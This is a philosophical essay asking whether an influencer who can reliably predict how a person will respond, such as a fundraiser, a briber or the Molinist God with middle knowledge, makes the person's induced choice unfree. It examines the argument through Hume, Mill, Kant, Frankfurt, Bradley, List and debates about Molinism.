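# Whether Reliably Predicting a Person's Response Makes Their Induced Choice Unfree

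## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Philosophers have long asked whether a choice can be free if the laws of nature had already settled it or God already knew what it would be. A narrower question concerns prediction by other people. Fundraisers, salespeople, negotiators and campaigners earn their living partly by predicting how people will answer requests, and some of them do it very well. Suppose one of them can predict almost with certainty that a person will agree to a particular form of request, and uses that form for that reason. Has the person who agrees chosen freely?

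A fundraiser has written to the same donor for many years. According to her records, he agrees to 60% of requests worded one way and 99% of requests worded another way. She uses the second wording, and he gives. Both wordings are truthful, and she does not threaten him. She is the influencer, the party who tries to bring about a choice, and he is the target. His gift is an induced choice, which is one that a target makes because of something the influencer said or arranged, without force.

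On one view the donor's yes works like a mechanism that the fundraiser operates, much as she might operate a vending machine once she has learned which button yields what. On the opposing view he gave for reasons of his own, and her knowing him well takes nothing away from that. The case for the mechanism view is the operator argument:

1. The influencer knows what the target would do under each approach she could take.
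2. She picks an approach under which the target complies.
3. So whether the target complies depends on the influencer's choice.
4. A choice that depends in this way on another person's choice is not free.

If all four hold, the induced choice is not free.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 only if some other approach would have failed. The wording makes no difference to a donor who says yes to every request, but it does affect some of the gifts from the donor in the example. If the percentages hold over the next hundred requests, he would say yes to the 99% wording 99 times and to the 60% wording 60 times. So on at least 39 occasions he would accept the 99% wording and refuse the 60% wording. The number can't exceed 40, because he would refuse the 60% wording only 40 times. He would make the other 59 or 60 gifts with either wording. The choice of wording therefore decides about four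 in ten of his gifts, though the fundraiser never learns which ones.

Every gift depends on her in the sense that he would have given nothing without a request, but that is equally true of the 60% wording and of every favour anyone has done because another person asked. If this dependence were enough for premise 4, no one could freely grant a request. The operator argument therefore requires something narrower, namely that the influencer chose, from several approaches, one she knew would work where others might not.

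### Foreseeing, causing and controlling

The argument gets some of its force from running together three relations that one person can have to another's choice.

The donor's sister may predict the gift as confidently as the fundraiser does, but she does nothing to influence it, and it is hard to see how her confidence could make his choice any less his own. The thought that it could comes from fatalism, the old argument that if it is already true that he will give, then he must give. Almost all philosophers reject this argument. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes truth from necessity, so a person can be able to do other things even if there is a full set of truths about what he will do.

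A person can cause a choice without foreseeing it. A newsreader who reports a flood may cause a viewer she has never heard of to donate money that evening, but no one would say that he was a mechanism she controlled.

Control involves more than either. Roughly, a person controls an outcome when she is aiming at it and could have got a different one by acting differently. Dennett's *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish control from causation. A gunner causes a shell's flight but cannot steer it after it leaves the barrel, whereas the pilot of a model aircraft can correct its course throughout its flight. A fundraiser's letter is like the shell, while a telephone call is closer to the aircraft because she can hear the listener hesitate and change her approach. But a gunner with good enough firing tables can hit her target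 without any steering. The operator argument relies so heavily on prediction because accurate prediction can replace the ability to correct.

Only some predictions let the predictor choose between a person's possible responses. A plain forecast, such as the sister's, is a prediction of what a person will do, made without acting on him. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what he would do if someone addressed him in a given way or put him in a given situation. "He will give this December" is a plain forecast. "He would give if the letter opened with last year's results, and might well not if it opened with this year's deficit" is a conditional forecast, and the fundraiser can use it to choose between two outcomes. The sister can't use her forecast this way, however accurate it is.

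In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias make the same point about a far more powerful influencer. They discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a goddess named Diana assembles a zygote so that the man who grows from it will decide, thirty years later, to steal. Diana has to work out what would happen from each of several starting states she could create, and then create one of them. Knowing the actual future would not be enough. Deery and Nahmias note that if she does not intervene, she is only predicting. They add that Mele and Derk Pereboom, who both use such cases to argue about free will, accept that prediction without intervention does not threaten freedom, or at least not in the way that manipulation supposedly does.

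Conditional forecasts are harder to get than plain ones. The textbook chapter *Free Will* gives the example of Acxiom, a marketing company that sorts consumers into 70 "life stage segments" by income, housing, diet, music and much else. A company that knows a man's segment may be able to predict what he is likely to buy, but not yet what he would buy after seeing one advertisement rather than another. For that, someone has to compare how people like him respond to each. Even the fundraiser's records could mislead her. If she happened to send the 99% wording only in years when the donor had received a bonus, the 99% may reflect the bonus. She would then be mistaking a plain forecast about a man with money to spare for a conditional one about the effect of her wording.

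### What the theory of free will supplies

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In the standard exact version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete description of the world at any one time and a complete specification of the laws entail a complete description of the world at any other time. Determinism does not imply that anyone could know the laws or use them to make predictions, so a deterministic world might contain no one able to foresee a given choice. Reliable prediction does not require determinism either, since a donor could say yes 99% of the time in a world whose laws are partly probabilistic.

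Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists have no opinion on whether it is true. Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free choice. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, are incompatibilists who believe that people do choose freely and that prior causes therefore do not determine every choice. Some libertarians say that the agent causes a free choice and no event in her history does, others that her motives cause it without making it inevitable, and a few that it has no cause. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who accept determinism and conclude that no one is free. According to Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' “Free Will”*, a 2009 survey of philosophers put compatibilists at just over 59%, libertarians at 13% and hard determinists at 12%.

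None of these positions settles the operator argument. A compatibilist could accept it by holding that other people's designs can undermine freedom in a way that impersonal causes don't. A libertarian could reject it by holding that the donor's choice was undetermined, and so free, even though the odds were 99 to 1. The argument would matter even to someone with no view about the laws of physics.

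Two further terms come from attempts to say what a free choice requires. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to notice reasons and to choose differently when the reasons differ. The best-known version, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, applies to the process that produced the choice, such as ordinary deliberation. That process must be able to recognize reasons, including moral ones, and to react to them. On their account, it can react if there is at least one possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which the same process operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person does otherwise for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will gives the contrasting example of Luke, an agoraphobic whom no reason would bring to go outside. The donor's 99% does not show whether he is responsive or like Luke, because all the requests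 behind that figure gave him much the same reasons. To find out, one would have to know what he would do if he heard, say, that the charity's treasurer had stolen the funds.

Sourcehood is the condition that an action come from the agent rather than from something outside her. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out a demanding version, on which an agent is the ultimate source of an act only if something necessary for it originates with her and no earlier conditions outside her guaranteed it. Determinism would make that impossible, because such conditions would have been in place before she was born. Many compatibilists require only that the act come from her own reasons-responsive deliberation or from desires she endorses on reflection.

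### Three things "free" can mean

A good deal of disagreement about the donor turns out to be disagreement about the word in premise 4.

Calling the donor's choice free may mean that he was able to do otherwise. On the strict reading, this requires that he could have refused with everything up to that moment exactly as it was. On the loose reading, it requires only that he would have refused if he had chosen to. Luke's case shows the problem with the loose reading, because he would go outside if he chose to but cannot choose to. Dennett objects to the strict reading, arguing that an ability shows itself across varied conditions and that rerunning identical ones would reveal nothing about it. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour can do 80, for example, though not with the accelerator exactly where it is. The donor does refuse one request in a hundred, but we cannot tell from the record whether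 this satisfies the strict reading, because the refusal may have come from chance in him or from a large bill that arrived that morning.

"Free" may instead mean that a person acted from his own reasons. Harry Frankfurt's examples, first published in 1969, aim to show that someone can do this without being able to do otherwise. In Fischer's version, a neurosurgeon, Black, has secretly fitted a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides on Clinton unprompted, and the device stays idle. He could not have voted differently, but the decision seems to be his. Critics reply that the device needs some sign of what Jones is about to do. If the sign guarantees his decision, the example assumes determinism and will not persuade an incompatibilist. If it does not, Jones could still have decided on Bush. The dispute continues,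 but most people can at least see that whether Jones acted from his own reasons and whether he could have done otherwise are separate questions.

The third meaning, and the closest to premise 4, is that his choice was not subject to another's will. Thomas Reid put the idea strongly in 1788, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He held that if another being caused a person's decision, whether directly or through instruments under its direction, the decision "is the act and deed of that being", and the credit or blame belongs wholly to that being. By this principle, the gift would be the fundraiser's good deed and the donor would deserve no thanks. But the principle may not apply here, since Reid was speaking of a cause with the power to produce the decision, and a wording that raises the chance of a gift from 60% to 99% may be something weaker.

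The familiar view that manipulated people are unfree also needs further argument before it applies to the donor. In the standard case, as Sripada (2011) describes it in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, one person uses conditioning or social engineering to covertly instil in another a whole set of desires and values that lead him to do what she wants. The fundraiser instils no such desires or values, but writes to suit the values the donor already has.

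Sripada sets out two rival accounts of why a manipulated person seems unfree. Incompatibilists say that he lacks ultimate control over what he does, while many compatibilists say that the manipulation has impaired his capacity to weigh and choose. Neither account explains why the fundraiser's letter in particular would make the donor unfree. If he lacks ultimate control because his values came from outside him, he lacked it before she wrote, and a truthful letter may leave his judgement intact. The operator argument therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that another person's informed selection takes away freedom, even when it adds no new values and does not impair judgement.

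### Which evidence bears on which premise

Proofs about the limits of prediction bear on premise 1, as do experiments that measure how often people comply and how well anyone can predict it. AI systems are also relevant to this premise because a detailed user model (the information a system stores or infers about a person and uses to predict their responses) might yield better conditional forecasts than any fundraiser could make. Premise 2 is about what influencers do with their forecasts, and it is seldom in doubt, since a fundraiser who knows which letter works will send it. Experiments in steering choices test premise 3 by comparing what the same kind of person does under different approaches. Theories of causation help determine when a choice's dependence on the approach amounts to control.

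Premise 4 is a claim about freedom, so no compliance rate, however high, could establish it. If the compatibilist case for predictable free choices succeeds, it counts against the premise. The most extreme test comes from theologians who imagine a planner able to forecast what each person would do in any situation. Court rulings are relevant because judges have had to decide whether a person is still responsible for an act that someone else foresaw and brought about. Surveys show whether ordinary people share the intuition behind premise 4, which matters a good deal if the argument relies on the ordinary meaning of "free", but much less if its defenders are willing to say that ordinary usage is mistaken.

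## The argument that predictable choices can be free

The standard compatibilist reply to the claim that prediction threatens freedom is that people predict one another all the time, often with great confidence. Hardly anyone considers a choice less free because a friend predicted it. The philosophers who developed this reply were mostly arguing about causal necessity, not fundraising, so it needs some adapting before it can count against the operator argument.

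### Why certainty about people seems harmless

In *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes a prisoner who has neither money nor influence. The gaoler's obstinacy convinces him as firmly as the walls and bars do that he cannot escape, and if he tries, he would rather work on the stone and iron than on the gaoler. When the guards take him to the scaffold, he is as sure that they will stay loyal as he is that the axe will cut. He finds the human decisions that lead to his death no less reliable than the physical events.

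Hume thought that necessity, for bodies as well as minds, meant only that events of one sort regularly follow events of another, and that observers learn to infer the second from the first. In that sense, a gaoler's refusal to let a prisoner out is necessary. Hume also counts it as free, because by liberty he means "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and the gaoler could open the door if he chose to. The prisoner lacks liberty because the door is locked, whether or not anyone can predict what he will do.

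Hume expected the objection that people often act in surprising ways. He answered that these surprises usually reflect what the observer does not know. An obliging man who gives a peevish reply may have toothache or have missed his dinner. Similarly, a peasant whose clock stops can say only that it often goes wrong, while a clockmaker can find the grain of dust that stopped it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that anyone who knew a man thoroughly, and knew all the inducements acting on him, could predict his conduct as surely as any physical event. Yet Mill says we do not feel less free when people who know us intimately are sure how we will act. We often take their doubt as a sign that they do not know us, and sometimes we resent it. An honest man, for example, would be hurt if his wife wondered aloud whether he would return a lost wallet.

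People can feel free and be mistaken, so the feeling is only modest evidence of freedom. Mill's explanation of why prediction seems threatening supports the reply better. He blames the word "necessity", which suggests that nothing could have stopped the event. A person without food will die whatever anyone does, but a person who has swallowed poison may be saved by an antidote. Both deaths have causes, but only the first is irresistible. Mill says human actions are like the second because, except in some cases of mania, no single motive has such complete power over a person that no other could influence him. So the fundraiser who is sure of a gift is sure that nothing will outweigh the donor's motive for giving, but she need not believe that nothing could.

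The philosopher Christian List (2025) gives a recent version of the reply in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where he concludes that free will does not require unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at restaurants, but each time the choice is still up to him. People are often predictable, he argues, because they choose for reasons that a predictor can understand. Hume had explained successful prediction by the regular connection between motives and actions. List adds that the predictor can follow the person's reasoning, whereas a planet has no reasoning for an astronomer to follow.

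### The shared argument

Hume, Mill and List differ on a good deal, but one line of argument is common to them or close to what each says:

1. People who know a person's character, motives and situation can often predict what he will choose.
2. They succeed because his choice depends on his character and motives.
3. A choice that depended on neither would be a matter of chance, and it would not be his in any sense that matters.
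4. So the dependence that makes prediction possible is one that a free choice needs, and successful prediction cannot by itself show that a choice is unfree.

Hume argues for step 3 at the greatest length. He says that liberty is real if it means freedom from constraint, but is the same thing as chance if it means freedom from necessity. In support, he says that people do not blame a man for what he does by accident or in ignorance, and that they blame him less for a hasty act than for a deliberate one because they learn less about his lasting character from it. If actions had no causes in character, he concludes, a man would be as innocent after a terrible crime as on the day of his birth.

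Many libertarians reject step 3, since they believe that a person's motives can cause a choice without making it inevitable. They have a point, at least about everyday cases. The donor agrees to 60% of the requests in the fundraiser's weaker wording, but her inability to predict each answer doesn't show that he chooses at random. His reasons may be closely balanced, or he may be responding to things that she doesn't know about, like the dust in Hume's clock. His claim to a choice would be undermined if it had no connection to his reasons, but that is much rarer than being unpredictable.

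So predictability is not a measure of freedom. If it were, the fundraiser would make the donor freer by replacing the 60% wording with the 99% wording. The reply can show that a predictable choice may be free, but not that it is free because it is predictable.

Step 2 is the weaker step, because phobias as well as stable reasons make people predictable. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against the older compatibilists, a girl called Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond puppy and a black one and tells her to pick whichever she likes. She happily picks the black one. Her case, like that of Luke the agoraphobic, is a problem for Hume's definition of liberty, which is the loose reading of being able to do otherwise. If her father had known of her condition, he could have predicted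 her choice as confidently as List's friends predict his order, without relying on any reason she had for preferring the black puppy.

A long record of giving doesn't show whether a man gives because he believes in the charity or because he can't bear to refuse anybody. List rightly claims only that an agent may be predictable because it chooses for intelligible reasons.

How well the compatibilist reply protects the donor's freedom therefore depends on why the 99% wording does better. If it opens with last year's results, and he cares whether his money achieves anything, the fundraiser has learned what he counts as a reason. But suppose the two letters contained the same sentences and differed only in the colour of the paper. She could predict him just as well, but she would be relying on a quirk of his. He would still have a reason for giving, the work of the charity. But on the 40 or so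 occasions in a hundred when he would have refused the other letter, his reasons would not explain why he said yes instead of no. The compatibilist reply protects his freedom much less in those cases.

### Kant's different ground

Immanuel Kant seems to give the boldest version of the same reply in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He says that if we knew all of a man's motives, even the smallest, and all the outside circumstances that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse of the sun or moon and still maintain that he is free.

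The person Kant imagines calculating a man's conduct knows more than Mill's intimates in one important way. This person knows how every outside occasion would affect the man, and so can also work out what he would do if the occasion were different. These are the conditional forecasts an influencer needs.

Kant, however, defends the man's freedom differently from Hume. A little earlier he considers the view that an action is free when its causes lie inside the agent, in his ideas and desires, and calls it a "wretched subterfuge". A clock's movements also have causes inside it, and he says that human freedom of this kind would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. He argues that the past is no longer in anyone's power, so if the past settles what a man does now, that action is not in his power either, even if its most recent causes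 were thoughts.

Kant escapes this conclusion by distinguishing the person as he appears in time from the person as he is in himself. Only the first has a past that settles his actions, and only the first can have his actions calculated. The second does not exist in time, so nothing comes before his choices to fix them, and his whole predictable character results from principles he freely adopts. Kant applies this to children who seem so wicked from an early age that people take them for born villains. He says that we still blame them and that they accept the blame. He thinks their consistent bad conduct results from evil principles they have willingly adopted.

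Kant's claim that a man could be free even if his conduct were as calculable as an eclipse depends on a self outside time. A modern reader who rejects that self cannot keep the claim, because without that self Kant would conclude that the man is not free. Such a reader can still use two of Kant's points. If the past settles what a man does, it does so whether or not anyone works it out, so merely calculating his conduct does not make him less free. A regular pattern in a person's conduct may also come from principles the person holds, so the pattern alone does not show that something is compelling him.

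Kant's solution also seems to count too many choices as free. If a man's whole life in time expresses a choice made outside time, neither a truthful letter nor a hypnotist's command would affect that choice. Kant does say, as most people would, that a man's conscience accuses him only if he was in his senses when he did wrong. But it is hard to see how a choice outside time could explain why being in his senses matters.

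### A watcher who never steps in

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. On his view, even if near-certain prediction left the target no real alternative, as someone defending the operator argument might say, that alone would not excuse the target.

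Fischer's example, with its device in the voter's brain, is a later version of one by Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's original, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. Black would go to great lengths to get his way, but he prefers not to reveal his intentions. So he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide and act as he wishes. Black never has to intervene, because Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants.

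Black contributed nothing to what happened, and without him Jones would have made the same decision for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. In *Frankfurt I*, his lecture notes on the paper, Richard Holton reports that Frankfurt replaces the old principle with a new one, under which a person is not responsible if he acted only because he could not have done otherwise. The donor gives because he wants the charity's work to go on, so the new principle would not excuse him even if the fundraiser's forecast had somehow made it impossible for him to refuse.

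The fundraiser's forecast does not remove any of the donor's options. In Frankfurt's example, Black removes Jones's alternative because he is ready to intervene, and his skill at judging what Jones will do only lets him know when to intervene. The fundraiser has no such plan if the donor refuses, so the donor is freer to refuse than Jones is to do otherwise. But Frankfurt's conclusion about Jones depends on Black never acting, and the fundraiser does act by sending the letter, so the conclusion can't simply be applied to the donor.

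Critics of the example object to the sign that Black needs to predict Jones's choice. Frankfurt had already addressed this objection in a note to *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. He supposes that Jones has often faced the same two options, and that his face has always twitched when he was about to choose the first and never when he was about to choose the second. Frankfurt admits that this assumes some causal relation between Jones's state when he twitches and what follows, but he denies that it begs the question about determinism. The course text *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out another objection, known as the "flicker of freedom". If Jones produces the sign himself and could have avoided doing so, he still has one small alternative. Frankfurt's defenders answer that a twitch or a blush is too slight to be what makes a person responsible.

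Some compatibilists think Frankfurt should not have attacked the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from that common-sense view. List also holds that free will requires alternatives. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Church, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. According to List, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

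List's main argument is that people have alternatives even if their brains work deterministically, because the exact state of a person's brain may allow only one next step while a coarser description of him, in terms of what he believes and wants, allows several. This may be a good reply to a physicist, but it is not obviously a good reply to the fundraiser. Her records already describe the donor at the coarser level, in terms of what he reads and does, and she finds him 99% predictable at that level. To answer her, List has to rely on his point about Luther and the drinks, that a person can be able to do otherwise and reliably not do so. That seems plausible of the donor but would be false of Danielle and the blond puppy, and again the degree of predictability does not explain the difference.

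Even if Frankfurt is right, his conclusion does not establish the one the compatibilist reply needs, for two reasons. Holton points out that Frankfurt is discussing moral responsibility, not freedom, so a defender of the operator argument could agree that the donor deserves credit for his gift and still call it unfree. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can accept Frankfurt's point entirely. Such a person might object that the action has its source outside the agent, which does not depend on whether the agent had alternatives. The operator argument can take the same form, with the fundraiser as the outside source. Deery and Nahmias's work on sourcehood addresses that version.

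### Being worked out like a sum

The English philosopher F. H. Bradley opened his *Ethical Studies* (1876) by asking what ordinary people mean by responsibility and whether the theories of free will and necessity fit that meaning. He rejected the idea that a free person must be unpredictable. He thought a man whose next action nobody could predict, not even the man himself, would be an idiot rather than a responsible agent.

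Bradley agrees with Mill that people don't mind being predicted by their friends. An ordinary man of settled character is pleased to hear that a friend said, "I know him, and he will do this." He may even insist on being predictable, telling people they should have known he could never do such a thing. But Bradley also identifies two predictions that the same man would mind.

In Bradley's first example, someone announces in advance which fruit a man will choose from a large selection, and does this on several occasions, with a different fruit each time. If the predictor explains that he has watched the man and knows his habits, the man is satisfied. Without an explanation, the man is very uncomfortable and feels that the predictor knows something he had no right to know. In the second example, a man of forty is shown a calculation, made before his birth, that deduces every event in his life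 from his natural endowment and the circumstances that would act on him. Bradley thinks the man would be perplexed and in a way outraged, but does not go so far as to say that he would doubt his responsibility. The man accepts that others can predict his acts from his character, but not that they could derive his character from things that are not him. To him, it would be as if another person had taken him apart and put him together again, "mastered and handled" like a dead thing.

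This is close to the picture behind the operator argument, and Bradley thought the man's reaction was sound. If somebody could fully explain a self by elements that are not that self, no self would be left to act or be held responsible. But Bradley thought nobody could do this. In his view, a character makes itself out of disposition and environment, and each part depends on the whole, so nobody can work out the person beforehand by adding up the parts.

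It is doubtful that explaining the self abolishes it. A full account of how an oak grew from soil, water and an acorn does not remove the oak. Mill had already dealt with the closest version of this worry, the view of Robert Owen's followers that a man's character is formed for him and not by him. Mill agreed that circumstances form a man's character, but he added that the man's own wish to change it is one of those circumstances, and by no means the least influential. He thought we are as able to make our own characters, if we will, as other people are to make them for us. And if a complete derivation of the self did threaten responsibility, it would do so simply by existing. As in Kant's eclipse example, someone's having the calculations would add nothing to the threat.

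Most of Bradley's objection does not apply to the fundraiser. She has watched the donor for years and forecasts from his record, like the observer who knew which fruit a man always takes. The objection applies more to a marketing company that has never met the donor and works from his income, housing and diet. The company is not calculating him before his birth, but it is inferring what he will do from facts that he would hardly recognise as his character, and he may well feel the same discomfort as the man with the fruit. That discomfort may be a good ground for complaint about intrusion, and Bradley notes that it is rude to claim to know a man better than he knows himself unless one is close to him. But it is not yet a reason to think that the donor's choice was unfree, and Bradley himself says that the discomfort is not, in the first place, about accountability.

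### Acting on the forecast

The predictors discussed so far have mostly only observed. Mill's intimates and List's friends do nothing with what they know. Hume's prisoner does act on his forecast, but by working on the wall instead of trying to influence the gaoler. He has no money to offer and is certain the gaoler will refuse whatever he tries. He can infer from his forecast that he has no control over the gaoler's choice, whereas the fundraiser can use hers to get a different answer. A defender of the operator argument can therefore accept everything Hume and Mill say about being predicted and still object to being steered.

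Another of Hume's examples is closer to her situation. A manufacturer counts on his servants' labour as much as on his tools, and would be equally surprised if either failed him. He offers wages because he expects people to work for them, and Hume does not think this makes the work unfree. But a wage is a standing offer to anyone, and the manufacturer did not choose it by studying one particular servant.

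Changing the prisoner's circumstances gives a closer test. Suppose he does have money, and knows his gaoler well enough to be sure that the man would refuse five guineas and take ten. He offers ten, and the gaoler opens the door. The first three premises of the operator argument are now true, because the prisoner knew what would happen under each approach, he picked one that would work, and whether the door opened depended on which he picked. By the fourth premise, the gaoler's choice was unfree. Yet most people would surely blame the gaoler, who could hardly excuse himself by pointing out that the prisoner knew his price, since the gaoler had weighed the money against his duty and taken the money. If that judgement is right, the fourth premise is false as a general claim, because a choice can depend on another person's informed selection and still be free.

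Suppose instead that the gaoler is a former soldier, drilled to obey a certain whistled signal before he can think, and that the prisoner knows the signal. The gaoler's response is no more predictable than before, but few people would say that he chose freely to open the door. The cases differ because the bribe gives him something to weigh, while the whistle makes him act without weighing anything. If near-certain prediction destroyed freedom, we should judge both cases the same way.

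The bribe example also bears on who is responsible. Hume considered an objection to his own view that resembles the operator argument, with God as the operator. A man who sets off a mine is responsible for all the consequences, however long the train of gunpowder, so if every human action follows from a first cause, whoever set that cause going must be the author of them all. Hume admitted that philosophy had not managed to clear God of the guilt, but he insisted that human beings are still guilty of their own acts, because a man who has been robbed does not resent the thief any less after hearing a theory about the universe. The matter is simpler between human beings. The prisoner is to blame for offering the bribe and the gaoler for taking it, and neither's blame eliminates the other's. Gunpowder bears no blame because it does not deliberate. Reid's principle that the deed belongs wholly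 to the being who caused the decision fails when the person in the middle still has a decision to make.

The reply does not address how a person's reasons are selected. The gaoler knows everything relevant to the prisoner's offer, but the donor may be less well informed. The fundraiser can truthfully report last year's results or this year's deficit, and she leaves out the one that would make him hesitate. He still chooses for a reason of his own and responds to it sensibly, but she has decided which reasons he considers. List's conditions for free will do not exclude this. One of them requires that the person's intentions make the difference to his actions, and the donor meets it because he would not give without intending to. The condition does not cover what made the difference to his intention, which in about 40 cases in a hundred was her choice of letter.

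Mill's account of moral freedom is more useful here, though he was not writing about people who influence others' choices. He says a person is free if he could resist his habits and temptations whenever he wanted to, without needing a stronger desire than he knows he can feel. A donor who learned how well the 99% wording worked on him, and disliked it, could decide to ask for the full accounts before answering any appeal. If he could keep to that, the fundraiser has succeeded so far partly because he did not mind the wording's effect on him or did not know about it. Her records would look the same in either case, though the two cases are very different.

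## Choices arranged by a planner who knows what each person would do

The fundraiser is an imperfect test of the operator argument because she is wrong about once in a hundred requests, and someone who thinks the donor gives freely can point to his refusals. Since the sixteenth century, theologians have debated the idea that God knows what every person would do in every situation and chooses the situations. The idea was meant to explain how God could govern the world without taking away anyone's freedom, but it is also a purer test of the operator argument, because God is never wrong.

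### From knowing to arranging

An older question was whether people are free if God knows the future. Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, argued in *On Free Choice of the Will*, finished in the 390s, that knowing in advance that a man will sin does not force him to sin. He added that God's foreknowledge does not make future events happen, just as memory does not make past events happen. Hume and Mill later made much the same point about gaolers and friends.

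Augustine's answer does not solve the whole problem. Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, sets out an argument that does not treat knowledge as a cause. Suppose that God cannot be mistaken, and that he believed yesterday that a man would raise his hand tomorrow. Nobody can now change what God believed yesterday, and the man cannot keep his hand down unless that belief was false. So it seems that he cannot keep his hand down. Some philosophers reply that God is outside time and therefore believed nothing yesterday. Others, following the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, say that a past belief about tomorrow is partly a fact about tomorrow, and so is not fixed yet. Whichever reply is best, the difficulty arises only for a predictor who cannot be wrong. The fundraiser is wrong about one case in a hundred, so it is not impossible for the donor to refuse her better letter.

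Knowledge of the future would also be of little use for planning. As Fischer explains, if God simply knew that people would freely do certain things, he would have to take those acts as given and could not use the knowledge to arrange anything different. Like the donor's sister, he would have only plain forecasts, but to plan he would need forecasts of what each person would do in different circumstances.

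According to Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows infallibly what every possible free creature would freely do in any possible situation. Molina called this middle knowledge. It is knowledge of counterfactuals of freedom, which are statements of what a person would freely do in a given situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* gives the example that if John were to ask Stefana to marry him, she would accept.

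Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, lays out God's planning in four steps. They follow one another in order of dependence and not in time. Applied to the proposal, they are:

1. God knows every necessary truth, including what is possible. He knows that Stefana could accept a proposal from John and that she could refuse it.
2. God knows every counterfactual of freedom. He knows that if John asked her, she would accept.
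3. God decides which people to create and which situations to put them in. He creates a world in which John asks her.
4. God knows, from his decision and the counterfactuals, everything that will happen. He knows that she will accept.

Middle knowledge is so named because it comes between knowing what could happen and knowing what will happen. It includes counterfactuals about what each person would do in a given situation. These could have been different, but God does not decide which of them are true. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, compares them to a hand of cards that nobody in particular dealt.

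Molina was what philosophers now call a libertarian about free choice, and so are his modern followers, the Molinists. They therefore distinguish two ways God can bring something about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, God strongly actualizes an event when he causes it, and weakly actualizes it when he puts a free person in circumstances in which that person will freely cause it. On this account, God weakly actualizes Stefana's yes, but she causes it.

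If Molina was right, the first three premises of the operator argument are true of God. He knows, with no margin of error, what each person would do under each approach, and he picks one that leads to the choice he wants. The person's choice depends on God's whenever the person would have chosen differently in another situation God could have arranged. But Molina's account does not involve determinism, and God need not deceive anyone or impair anyone's judgement. The remaining premise, premise 4, is that a choice which depends in this way on another's choice is not free.

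The philosopher Alvin Plantinga also holds that there are truths about what any possible person would freely do. Richard Gale argued that Plantinga's God interferes with people's judgement, because he controls their behaviour by settling their psychological makeup. Gale also argued that this God causes everything people do, in the sense of "cause" that matters for assigning responsibility. Morriston rejects both arguments in *Does Plantinga's God Have Freedom-Canceling Control Over His Creatures?* Whether or not Morriston is right, a libertarian can answer the first argument by saying that a person's character inclines him without settling what he does.

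### What even this planner cannot do

On the Molinist view, God cannot arrange for a man to betray his friend freely if the man would refuse in every situation where he was free to do so. According to Bergmann, when Molinists say that God has full control, they mean that God can bring about any free act that someone would perform in some situation, and that no other free acts ever happen.

Rubio asks what would follow if the counterfactuals left God almost nothing to choose. Suppose that for each possible person there were a single truth of the form "if this person existed, she would have the following career", covering everything she ever did. God could then decide whether to create her, but not what she did. He could not even decide whether to create each person separately, because a woman whose career includes a conversation with Jones cannot exist without Jones. Rubio offers this as an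 objection to Molinism, which holds that God can plan. It also shows that God would have no more power over such a person than the fundraiser has over a donor who always says yes, because even God has power over a person only if she would act differently in different situations.

The fundraiser's 99% falls short of middle knowledge, but the reason depends on what accounts for the missing 1%. Following the philosopher David Lewis, many treat "if asked, he might refuse" as the denial of "if asked, he would agree". Bergmann thinks this is right for one sense of "might", but that in another sense the speaker means only that, for all she knows, he would refuse. If the fundraiser's "might" expresses only her ignorance, there may be a truth on each occasion about what the donor would do, and Molina's God would know it. If the 1% is instead chance in the donor himself, no such truth exists, and even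 God could know only the odds.

Some critics of Molina think that counterfactuals of freedom, which are claims about what a person would freely do in a given situation, are never true. One argument is that nothing could make such a claim true when the person may never face the situation or even exist. If these critics are right, the planner is impossible. The objection from manipulation is that even if such claims are true, people might not be free if God used them to arrange their choices.

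### The manipulation objection

William Hasker and Nick Trakakis are among the philosophers who have argued that nobody would be free under such a planner. Bergmann divides their objection into three claims: God uses his knowledge of what people would do in various circumstances to put them in those where they will behave as he chooses; this is manipulation; and it prevents their actions from being genuinely free. As Bergmann notes, the first claim only states what Molinists believe, and the second adds a label. The objection therefore depends on the third claim, which is premise 4 again.

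Trakakis tries to support it with a story about a father who knows how his son would turn out at each of two schools and chooses the school accordingly. The boy develops freely within the school, but Trakakis thinks his growth has a contrived quality because his father has guaranteed that it can go in only one direction. Real parents choose schools for the same reason, with much worse information, and few people would say their children grow up unfree. If the boy is unfree, it must be because of the guarantee.

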